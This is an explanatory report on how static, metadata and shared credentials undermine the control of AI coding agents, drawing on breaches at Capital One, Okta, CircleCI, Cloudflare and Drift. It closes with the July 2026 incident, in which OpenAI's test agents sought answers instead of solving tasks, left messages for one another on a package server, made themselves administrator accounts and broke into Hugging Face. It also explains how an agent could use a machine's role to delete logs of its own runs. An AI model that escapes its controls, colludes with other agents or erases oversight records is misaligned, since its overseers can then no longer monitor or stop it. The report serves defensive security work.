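GitGuardian recommends replacing stored secrets in stages. A company first moves its existing secrets into a vault, so that programs fetch them from one place. It then automates rotation, which is much easier once there are no copies elsewhere. Finally, it gives each program its own identity to use instead of a stored secret, for instance through SPIFFE, a set of open standards for this purpose.

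Expiry protects against the use of copied credentials, but it does much less against a program that is still running and can request new ones. An agent that can renew its token every hour effectively has a permanent one. To limit such an agent, the token service has to tie each token to a particular run and refuse to renew it once the run has ended or staff have stopped it.

### The first credential

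A program must prove its identity to get a short-lived credential, and that proof is itself a credential. If the company gives the program a stored key for this purpose, it still has a static secret. That key may also be more valuable than the ones it replaced, because anyone who holds it can get every credential the token service issues to that program.

One way around this is for the platform to confirm the program's identity, as in the example above, which it can do because it started the program. This works well in a company's cloud but less well on an engineer's laptop, where many coding agents run. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping the first key in a security chip that never releases it. In the cloud, the hardware would also have to confirm that the expected software was running before an agent could use its keys. A person would approve each agent's permissions in advance with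 a passkey, a login method that uses a key on the person's own device.

The proposal's author has not yet built a full implementation, and the design does not cover an attacker with administrator rights on the engineer's machine. An AI agent with such rights could not copy the key out of the chip, but it might still get the chip to sign requests.

Even a good solution leaves a few long-lived keys, because the platform and the token service need signing keys of their own. The Microsoft case shows how much depends on them. An attacker with the signing key can make a new token whenever the old one expires, so short token lifetimes are no protection. A company that adopts federated identity replaces thousands of scattered secrets with a handful of keys whose theft would be far more serious. This improves security only if the company guards those keys closely and rotates them. The Cyber Safety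 Review Board found that other cloud providers already had security controls for their identity systems that Microsoft lacked, which suggests that protecting these keys is feasible at scale.

### Why old systems resist the change

Replacing an old key is risky when nobody knows what depends on it. GitGuardian describes keys that teams have built into software images, copied into several repositories and shared with suppliers. If a team replaces the key but misses one copy, whatever uses that copy stops working. Many teams therefore leave a leaked key in place to reduce the risk of an outage.

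Teams have an incentive to delay replacing keys. If a replacement causes an outage, the effect is immediate and everyone knows which team caused it, whereas a theft may come years later or never, and investigators may be unable to trace it to the key. Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys after an outage fits this pattern. The fear of outages is reasonable, and short-lived credentials can cause them too. If the token service fails, every program that depends on it stops working as its current token expires.

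Some older services accept only a password or a fixed key. *Agent Authenticator* accommodates these services with a go-between similar to the proxies described earlier. The credential remains static, but fewer programs can read it.

New systems can have the same problem. GitGuardian found that set-up guides for MCP tools often tell users to put keys directly into a configuration file. Companies that follow these guides create static secrets that someone will later have to find and replace.

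### Which assumptions static credentials threaten

Limited access is the most vulnerable of the five assumptions in a control argument, because an agent's effective access can depend on secrets that staff left behind years ago. A control argument that covers six months has to account for every old secret that still works, including any that leaked before that period.

Static credentials also make it harder to shut down an agent effectively. If an agent has only one-hour tokens, staff can end the run, block renewals and know that any copied tokens will stop working within the hour. If it has read static keys, staff have to work out which ones and replace each of them, which may cause the outages that discouraged rotation. Static keys can also weaken the separation between runs, because one run could leave a key in shared storage for another to use months later.

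Logs can give an incomplete record of an intrusion because a password or key can stay exposed for longer than the logs are kept. Microsoft's standard log retention was 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the 2023 email intrusion may therefore have started earlier than the company had published. Microsoft also had no logs that could establish when the group behind the intrusion stole the key.

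Restricting what a key can access matters more for protecting oversight than making the key expire quickly. But if a permanent key opens the monitoring system, the company has to keep it away from every agent for as long as the key exists.

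## Cloud metadata services

Cloud providers can issue short-lived credentials to a program that has no stored key. They do this through a metadata service, an address that programs on a cloud machine can query for temporary credentials and facts about the machine. The provider doesn't need a password because it started the machine and knows who rents it. However, the service identifies the machine rather than the individual program, so by default any program on the machine can obtain the same credentials.

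### How a program gets the machine's credentials

Suppose a company rents a machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A program on the machine uploads records of the coding agent's runs to log storage. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how such a program normally gets its credentials:

1. An administrator creates a role, which is a named set of permissions, and attaches it to the machine. This role allows access to the log storage.
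2. The upload program asks the metadata service for the role's credentials. AWS's standard software libraries do this automatically.
3. The metadata service returns temporary credentials with an expiry time.
4. The program uses them to sign its request to the storage service, which checks that the role permits the upload.
5. AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and the program fetches them.

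The metadata service therefore removes the need for many static keys.

Nothing in the sequence establishes which program made the request in step 2. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that any software running on the machine may be able to view its metadata. On Google's service, too, any process that can query the address has access to all the values there, according to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*. The credentials identify the same role to the storage service whichever program presents them.

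### Code written by a model

On a conventional server, letting every program request the same credentials is often tolerable because the company chose all the programs. A coding agent, however, writes and runs new ones. If its commands run on the machine that uploads the logs, the agent can request the same credentials as the upload program. If those credentials also allow deletion, the agent can delete the records of its own runs.

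Searching the machine's files for secrets would not reveal this problem, because the credentials do not have to be stored in a file. An analyst working out the agent's effective access therefore has to include the machine's role from the start. A red team will also miss the problem if its test machine has no role attached but the production machine does.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, reports in *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that the Shai-Hulud malware family already collects short-lived credentials from metadata services, as well as secrets from files. Such malware spreads through software packages, so an agent that installs a harmful package could unintentionally expose the credentials for the machine's role. Datadog also lists exposed metadata among the ordinary weaknesses that autonomous agents now combine in intrusions lasting several days. OpenAI's models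 obtained temporary machine credentials at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Capital One breach

The standard example of stolen metadata credentials is the 2019 breach of Capital One, a US bank. The intruder was Paige Thompson, an engineer who had left Amazon more than two years before she began hacking its cloud customers. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling, describes how she scanned millions of internet addresses for vulnerable systems. She obtained credentials from at least 200 entities and stole data from at least 30 of them.

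According to the court, Thompson took the personal information of 98 million Americans from Capital One. The bank announced that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, as Banking Dive reported. The data came from credit card applications filed between 2005 and 2019 and included names, birth dates and self-reported income. Thompson also took credit scores, balances and payment histories. The stolen data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to Fortune (2020).

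She got in through a badly configured firewall. Krebs on Security (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that the firewall could be made to relay requests to the metadata service. This kind of flaw, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on the outsider's behalf, is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The metadata service accepted the requests because they came from the right machine.

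The credentials would have been much less useful with narrower permissions. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in the trade publication CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's chief security officer wrote that Capital One's permissions were "likely broader than intended". A firewall filters web traffic and has little need for access to credit card applications. The Ninth Circuit notes that Thompson downloaded data only where the credentials permitted it. This may partly explain why she took data from far fewer entities than she took credentials from, although the court doesn't give a reason for the difference.

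Capital One learned of the theft from an outside cybersecurity professional, whom Thompson had messaged about it in June 2019. She had also used companies' credentials to create servers in their cloud accounts, mined cryptocurrency on those servers, and deleted the evidence of the mining from the companies' logs.

The OCC (2020), the US regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to establish effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the public cloud and failing to correct the deficiencies in time. According to Fortune, the regulator also faulted the bank's internal audit for missing numerous weaknesses in its cloud management. The Federal Reserve took separate action against the bank but did not fine it. Capital One also paid customers $190 million in a settlement, according to the Associated Press' *A former tech worker was sentenced to probation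 and time served* (2022).

A jury convicted Thompson in 2022 of wire fraud and computer crimes. The judge sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation. The Ninth Circuit vacated that sentence as unreasonably lenient. The same judge again imposed time served, now with five years of supervised release, and kept a restitution order of $40.7 million, CyberScoop reported.

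### Amazon's share of the blame

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon knew or should have known about the risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF) and shared responsibility for the theft. According to CRN, they wrote in their letter that Google had included mandatory protection in its cloud since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017.

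AWS called the letter baseless and argued that Capital One's firewall error had let the intruder in, after which she could have used several methods other than SSRF to reach the data. AWS also said it gave customers clear guidance on protecting themselves and knew of no other noteworthy SSRF compromises among them.

Amazon is right that Capital One controlled the firewall and the permissions, and the regulator's findings support putting much of the blame on the bank. But a provider can expect some customers to make configuration errors, and only Amazon could change how its metadata service responded to those errors. The number of organisations that lost credentials to Thompson strengthens the senators' case for safer defaults, although the Ninth Circuit does not say that they all had the same flaw.

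Amazon responded by promising to scan for misconfigured customer firewalls and to help customers set the narrowest possible permissions, according to SecureWorld. Later in 2019 it released a second version of the metadata service. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* linked one of the new protections to the kind of firewall mistake behind the Capital One breach. Amazon still described the first version as "fully secure" and left it on by default.

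### What the second version protects against

In the first version, a program could obtain credentials with a single request, but the second version requires it to open a session first. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the program receives a secret session token, which it must include in every later request. The token lasts at most six hours and works only on the machine where the session began. The program must open the session with a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. AWS found that this combination protects against the vast majority of SSRF flaws.

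A limit on network hops (each time a machine forwards traffic is one hop) adds further protection. By default, the reply containing the session token cannot be forwarded, so it does not get past the machine that requested it. This helps if someone has accidentally configured that machine to pass traffic between networks.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that Google and Microsoft enforce comparable protections by default. Their services require a fixed marker in each request. AWS argues that its session tokens are stronger than a fixed marker alone.

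These measures mainly protect against outsiders who relay requests through a machine. They do little against a program running on the machine itself, which can open a session in the normal way. Upgrading every machine to the second version fixes much of the weakness behind the Capital One breach, but a coding agent on one of those machines may still be able to obtain the credentials for that machine's role.

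The hop limit can help when the agent runs in a container, which packages a program with its supporting files and isolates them from other programs on the machine. Traffic to a container usually makes an extra hop, so a limit of one keeps the session token from reaching it. According to documentation from the software vendor Convox, this works only if the administrator has also switched off the first version of the metadata service, which doesn't use session tokens. Convox's product sets the limit to three by default so that existing programs in containers keep working. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* says that a limit of one can cause problems for containers.

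### Separate identities and blocked addresses

A more precise remedy is to give each container or other workload its own identity. The upload program would then receive credentials for the log storage, while the agent's container would receive credentials for one repository or none. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* lists ways to do this at all three large providers, including roles for individual service accounts at Amazon, Workload ID at Microsoft and Workload Identity Federation at Google.

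Separate identities do not help if the agent can still obtain the machine's own role. This is a common risk with Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines. Datadog warned in a 2024 study that, by default, an attacker who compromises one pod (a small group of containers) could steal the credentials of the underlying machine, which often hosts dozens of applications. Datadog found that machines in 10% of clusters on Amazon's Kubernetes service had dangerous permissions, such as full administrator access or access to all stored data. The company recommends giving applications separate identities and blocking their access to the machine's credentials.

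Administrators can keep an agent from obtaining the machine's credentials by blocking the metadata address. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* describes local firewall rules that can stop some or all processes on a machine from contacting it. Customers can also switch the service off. Blocking suits an agent's sandbox because an agent repairing a failing test doesn't need the machine's credentials. However, any trusted program behind the same block needs another source of credentials. A block on selected processes works only if the agent lacks administrator rights on the machine, since an administrator can change the rules.

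Some companies also use a data perimeter, which restricts a cloud service to accepting requests from trusted accounts or networks. Datadog's 2026 study found that 55% of organisations used one in AWS, up from 40% in 2025. A perimeter can make stolen credentials useless on an outsider's computer. It offers much less protection against an agent that uses them from the company's own machine, because those requests come from inside the trusted network.

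### How many machines require the second version

The latest published adoption figure is from 2025, when Tafani-Dereeper reported that half of AWS virtual machines enforced the second version. The study covered thousands of Datadog customers using the three large clouds. These customers may be more attentive to security than average, and Datadog doesn't report results for AI companies separately. The 2026 edition of the study gives no new figure for this measure.

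Adoption has grown quickly from a low start. Datadog Security Labs estimated that as few as 7% of AWS virtual machines enforced the second version in September 2022, about three years after its release. It reported that the share was 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024.

Defaults explain part of the delay, because changing them for new machines does not affect old ones that are still running. In 2024, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks enforced the second version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Amazon announced in November 2023 that its new machine types would support only the second version, but customers could still enable the first during the transition (InfoQ, 2023).

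Many companies could have enforced the second version without breaking anything. In Datadog's logs, 70% of machines had used only that version in the previous two weeks, but fewer than half of those machines enforced it, so the first version remained available on the rest.

Overly broad permissions were also common. In the 2024 study, 17.6% of AWS machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to read everything in an account's main storage service. Datadog found that 33% of Google Cloud machines had sensitive permissions through a default service account. Requiring the second version of the metadata service on such machines makes the credentials harder to steal but does not reduce what a thief or an agent could do with them.

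### Lifetime and scope

Metadata credentials expire automatically, which shortens the exposure window after a leak, but Thompson still stole the records of almost 100 million people. If each of 98 million records took up one kilobyte, a program could copy them all in about 13 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, so a one-hour credential would allow the theft. Restricting the credential's scope so that it could not read the records would prevent the theft, even if the credential never expired.

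Expiry also doesn't undo what someone has already done with a credential. A server normally keeps running after the credential used to create it expires, and a deleted log or changed permission stays that way until someone restores it.

A control argument's assumption of limited access is the one most directly at stake, because the agent can use every permission the company has given the machine. If those permissions include changing monitors or deleting logs, the assumption that oversight is protected fails too. Even if nobody deletes anything, the cloud provider's logs may show only that the machine's role made a request, so staff may be unable to tell whether it came from the agent or the trusted program beside it.

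Runs that share a machine can also share its cloud role, which weakens the separation between them. An agent is harder to shut down if the role allows it to start new servers, because staff then have to find and stop every server it created.

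## Credentials shared across systems, and the difficulty of revoking them

A shared credential is one that several programs, runs or systems use, such as a cloud role available to every program on a machine. Companies also share credentials outside the cloud. A team may copy one API key into a dozen scripts, or run all its nightly jobs under a single service account.

Suppose the company in the earlier examples has one service account for its whole agent platform. The coding agent uses it to download packages, the monitoring software uses it to store records, and a deployment tool uses it to install new software. If the account's credential leaks from any of these systems, whoever obtains it can access all of them. All the agent's runs also share the account, which violates the control argument's assumption that runs are separate. OpenAI had a shared credential of this kind for a package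 server in the July 2026 incident.

With a shared credential, the company also can't identify which system took an action, so the assumption of a complete record fails even if the log includes every action. Staff who notice a deleted file can't tell whether an agent, the monitor or the deployment tool deleted it.

Revoking a credential that an agent shares with the monitoring and deployment systems would stop the agent, but it would also stop those systems just when staff need them. If staff first check what else uses the account, the agent keeps running while they do. The assumption that staff can shut the agent down therefore fails, or holds only if the company accepts an outage.

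### Common-cause failure

Developers usually rely on several safeguards, expecting one to work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the second case, nine of the ten add no protection. The paper is about methods for aligning AI, but the same arithmetic applies to access controls.

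Most real systems fall between these extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox limits what an agent can reach, a monitor flags what it does, and each fails in 5% of attempts to cause serious harm. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attempts.

Now suppose that one service account administers both, and that in 2% of attempts the agent obtains its credential and defeats both safeguards. This 2% is part of each safeguard's 5%, so neither is less reliable than before. Let p be the failure rate of each safeguard and c the share of attempts in which the shared credential defeats both. If their other failures are independent, then:

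P(both fail) = c + (p − c)² / (1 − c) = 0.02 + 0.03² / 0.98 ≈ 0.021

The joint failure rate is about 2.1%, roughly eight times the rate for independent safeguards. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared credential, and engineers call them common-cause failures.

Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because each still fails 5% of the time. The share of attempts in which at least one safeguard fails drops from 9.75% to about 7.9%, so a company that counts individual failures might think its security had improved. Reducing each safeguard's own failures from 3% of attempts to 1% would help little, because both would still fail together in about 2.0% of attempts. Separate credentials would help much more. If they reduced the common-cause share to 0.2%, both safeguards would fail together in about 0.4% of attempts, even if each still failed 5% of the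 time.

Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, which is 0.4 in the example. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 puts the beta factor at roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. Even at 0.05, the two safeguards would fail together in about 0.5% of attempts, twice the rate if their failures were independent. The paper estimates a much higher beta factor, about 0.46, for AI auditors built on models from seven vendors. That estimate concerns weaknesses that AI models have in common, so it can't be used to predict how often a shared credential would defeat two safeguards.

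The formula may also be too optimistic, because safeguards with no shared parts can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the hard cases.

Other fields keep protection separate from normal operation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system at ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the detector's routine controls. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a monitor whose credentials are never available to the platform running the agent.

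### Separate credentials in one store

Systems can also fail together when they have different credentials but one company stores them all. The sales software company Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Many businesses connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records, and Drift held authentication tokens for these connections. The Record reported that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole its customers' tokens.

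Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

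The intruder then searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords. One victim was Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to websites. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. The company searched the same text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

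Okta, which provides login services, was also a Drift customer. The intruder tried to use the tokens for Okta's Salesforce account but failed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) attributes the failure to restrictions that let a program use a token only from approved network addresses. Okta sells security products and has an interest in presenting the incident this way, but the case does show that a company can limit the damage from a supplier's leak. Like a data perimeter, though, an address restriction would be less effective against an AI agent on an approved machine.

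### Chains of identities

The Drift intruder went from a code repository account to a cloud environment, then to customer records and the credentials inside them. In a large company, no one can find all such chains of access by reading lists of permissions. *Heat-ray*, a 2009 paper from Microsoft, describes how defenders can find the few permissions whose removal would break the most chains.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) represents a company as a graph in which each machine, account and group of accounts is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first also controls the second. For example, an arrow leads from a machine to the account of an engineer who is logged in there, and another leads from that account to each other machine she administers. If a path of arrows leads from one machine to another, an intruder on the first can take over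 the second. The paper calls this spread an identity snowball attack.

The team used eight and a half days of data, collected in March 2007, from an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They picked 1,000 machines at random as starting points. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 others.

Heat-ray searches for a small set of arrows whose removal would divide the graph into large, separate parts. It proposes these changes to an administrator, who rejects any that would stop people from doing their jobs. The software learns from those decisions and makes new proposals. Ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were practical. With those changes, the number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 to 453 after the first round and to 41 after the tenth, a total reduction of 96%.

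Simple rules of thumb worked less well than Heat-ray. Removing the administrative rights of the most powerful groups left 503 dangerous starting points, and restricting where powerful accounts could log in left 776. Applying both rules still left more than 240. The rules are applied to each permission separately, whereas Heat-ray calculates how removing a permission would affect the whole graph.

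Some of the team's most important changes were to shared accounts. The easiest way to run a script on many machines is to log in to all of them with one powerful account, but then an intruder on any of them can take over the rest. The team instead had the script create a temporary account on each machine and delete it afterwards. Converting one existing script took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

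These results are calculations from one organisation's records, so they don't show how many real intrusions the changes would have stopped. The graph also leaves out passwords stored in files, so an AI company using this method to measure an agent's effective access would need to add an arrow for every secret the agent can read.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) reports that automated tools such as BloodHound have made analysis of such graphs standard practice for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. But it also cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks still had at least one path to the most critical accounts and resources. Networks drift away from good practice as administrators make configuration errors and log in where they shouldn't. A control argument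 that covers six months therefore needs repeated analysis throughout that period.

Some permissions have to stay because people need them for their work. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) assumes that defenders can remove only a fixed number of permissions and must leave certain ones in place. In Ngo's methods, an administrator answers questions about risky paths, and the methods aim to break all of those paths with as few questions as possible.

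### Identifying who used a shared account

In autumn 2023 an intruder entered Okta's customer support system through a service account. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) explains that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password was saved in that profile. Okta thinks the password most likely leaked through a compromise of the employee's personal Google account or device. The company had therefore been unknowingly sharing the credential with an account it did not control.

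Okta's customer 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. A second customer, BeyondTrust, reported a problem on 2 October. Okta's investigators examined the records of support cases for two weeks without noticing the intruder's downloads, because the system had logged them as a different type of event. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that the intruder had used. Three days later Okta traced the address to the service account, which it disabled on 17 October, 18 days after the first report.

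Most of the evidence was in the logs throughout, but the account name did not identify the intruder. An AI company might also be able to use logged addresses and times to work out which agent used a shared account, but this would be slow, and it would fail if many runs used the same address.

The intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers. Some of these files contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in without another password check, and the intruder used them to take over five customers' sessions. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the breach had exposed data on all of the support system's customers.

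### Revocation after two breaches

CircleCI runs a service that automatically builds and tests software. Customers store passwords and keys there so that the service can reach their other systems. In December 2022 an intruder used malware on a CircleCI engineer's laptop to steal a login session that had already passed a second-factor check. The engineer could issue access tokens for production systems, so the intruder was able to copy customers' passwords and keys. The stolen data was encrypted, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running program.

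On 4 January 2023 CircleCI told customers to rotate every secret they had stored with it. It revoked one class of its own tokens within an hour of sending the notice. Its customers' GitHub tokens took just over a week, even though CircleCI worked with GitHub to raise the limit on how fast it could send requests.

Customers had to replace most of the other secrets themselves, in the systems those secrets opened. Zuber (2023) explained in *CircleCI security alert* that removing a secret from CircleCI was not enough, because the stolen copy would still work. CircleCI could not tell whether anyone had used the stolen secrets elsewhere, though fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access by the time it published its findings. It gave customers a tool that listed their stored secrets, and in March it improved the tool to find secrets they might not see in the normal interface, such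 as those left over from deleted projects. Some customers may therefore have believed in January that they had replaced all their secrets when they had not.

One CircleCI customer was the UK's Ministry of Justice, which runs a cloud platform for its own software teams. Its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) states that teams had shared service accounts between parts of the platform that were supposed to be separate. This exposed more systems than staff had first expected, and they decided to rotate every secret in use on the platform. The work took five phases and 673 hours, or about four weeks. A control argument that needs staff to stop an agent within minutes could not rely on a process this slow.

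Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach shows how missing a few credentials can undo a large rotation effort. On 18 October 2023, an intruder used a session token from Okta's files to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, then tried to rotate every credential the breach had exposed. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare missed one service token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

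In mid-November the intruder used the remaining credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The intruder then used the administrative rights of one of the service accounts to create an ordinary-looking user account as a way back in, and later installed remote-control software and viewed 120 code repositories. On 23 November the security team received an automated alert that someone had added the service account to an administrator group. Staff disabled the service account 35 minutes later and found the new user account 48 minutes after that. But the intruder stayed active until the next morning, about 18 hours after the service account was disabled, and staff removed the remote-control software shortly afterwards.

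Cloudflare says the intruder reached no customer data and could not enter its global network. One of the four credentials Cloudflare missed in its rotation gave access to a cloud environment with no connection to either, so its exposure did little harm. Keeping these systems separate limited the damage from the incomplete rotation.

### What complete revocation requires

To revoke credentials completely, a company needs an inventory of what each one gives access to, where the copies are and when a program last used it. Cloudflare's staff left four credentials in place because they seemed unused, but unused credentials are the safest to revoke, since revoking them breaks nothing. If a credential turns out to be in use, the resulting fault reveals which program depends on it.

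Each credential also needs a named owner who knows what it is for and can approve its replacement at any hour. Okta notes that the old service accounts intruders exploit often lack a clear owner. If a credential has no owner, the security team must either find out what it is for during the emergency or choose between revoking it, which risks an outage, and leaving it active while exposed.

A company should test how it replaces a credential before an emergency. In a planned replacement, the system accepts both the old and the new credential while engineers switch each program to the new one. They cancel the old one once the logs show that nothing still uses it. During an intrusion this overlap is dangerous because the intruder can use the old credential too, so the company may have to cancel it at once and repair whatever breaks. Teams that rotate credentials regularly will already know what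 is likely to break. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare disconnected all the outside services linked to its Salesforce account, issued new secrets for them and began rotating those secrets every week.

The company must also cancel anything created with the credential. Okta revoked the session tokens in the stolen files on the day it disabled the service account, but it had to revoke more two days later, when delayed logs showed that the intruder had taken other files. Some services issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens for Drift on 20 August 2025. If they had revoked only the access tokens, the intruder could have used the refresh tokens to get new ones. A company also has to look for accounts, running programs and changed permissions that an intruder has left behind, such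 as the user account the intruder created at Cloudflare.

Customers and partners need to know why a credential was cancelled. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) it did not mention the token theft. A customer who only reconnected the two services would have had no reason to look for passwords in the stolen records. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August.

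### Why companies keep sharing credentials

A shared account is quick to set up. An engineer requests one set of permissions, stores one secret and reuses it for each new script. With separate credentials, the engineer has to create, store, restrict, renew and eventually revoke each one, while the security team gets most of the benefit.

Sharing also becomes harder to undo over time, because more programs may start using the key. Suppose twenty programs use one key, and each independently has a 5% chance of failing when engineers replace the key. There is then a 64% chance that at least one program will fail, compared with 5% for a key that only one program uses.

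Even work meant to make revocation safer can cause outages. Cloudflare once released a feature to show administrators when each service token was last used, so that they could safely remove unused ones. Cloudflare later explained that the release accidentally overwrote other information about the tokens, making them invalid for the affected accounts. Two of those accounts powered multiple Cloudflare services, which began to fail.

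Gainsight, which makes customer-management software, had a similar reason for letting its tokens last for years. In November 2025 intruders used old tokens for its Salesforce connection, potentially affecting more than 200 Salesforce customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). The tokens dated from 2017 to 2023. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, wrote that long-lived tokens were common across the industry because frequent expiry breaks connections and automated work. Gainsight's tokens now refresh every few hours, and each refresh token works only once. The company made these changes within weeks of the incident, so they were evidently manageable once they became a priority.

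Cleaning up after a breach can take far more work than preventing one. After an intrusion in November 2023, Cloudflare rotated more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The work was the company's highest priority for over a month, even though it had found no harm to customers.

Automatically issuing short-lived credentials makes it much easier to give each system its own. CircleCI recommends this to its customers, and the Ministry of Justice planned a similar change after spending four weeks rotating credentials.

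A company that cannot separate all its shared credentials at once could start with those that open both an agent's working environment and the systems that monitor or stop it. In the earlier example, such a credential accounted for nearly all of the 2.1% joint failure rate. Sharing a token that can only download public packages is much less dangerous.

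## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited several software flaws and used credentials at almost every stage, beginning with one that OpenAI had given them. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Together, the three accounts are detailed enough to check a control argument's five assumptions against each credential.

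The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, played a smaller part.

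| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents on OpenAI's package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the activity, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under the load; OpenAI rebuilds it and removes the shared credential |
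| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user tokens |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Agents steal the package server's signing key |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | Other agents reuse the key and read 956 secrets at OpenAI; an alert starts the investigation |
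| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |

### The shared package credential

OpenAI ran each test in its own container. The containers had no direct internet connection, but agents needed software packages, so OpenAI hosted a copy of JFrog's package server, Artifactory. Many research workloads used the same credential to access it. OpenAI called this a reader credential in its timeline, but agents could also use it to store files on the server.

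On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. OpenAI states that the agents built it using the shared credential, without exploiting any vulnerability. The assumption that runs were separate had therefore failed two months before the intrusion. Containers kept the runs apart, but the credential gave all of them write access to the same server.

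A credential that could only download packages would have closed the message board. If every run could still write to the same storage, giving each run its own credential would have left the board open, but the record would have shown which run wrote each note. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its test environment was meant to address.

On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. Exploiting the flaw required a valid credential, which every workload that used the server had. Within 22 minutes of obtaining administrator access, the agents had created two administrator accounts of their own. From then on, revoking the shared credential would not have shut them out, because the new accounts did not depend on it. The agents kept control of the server until the outage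 on 4 July.

### What stayed open after its removal

Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. On 5 July they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the time a rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the flawed route to administrator access and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

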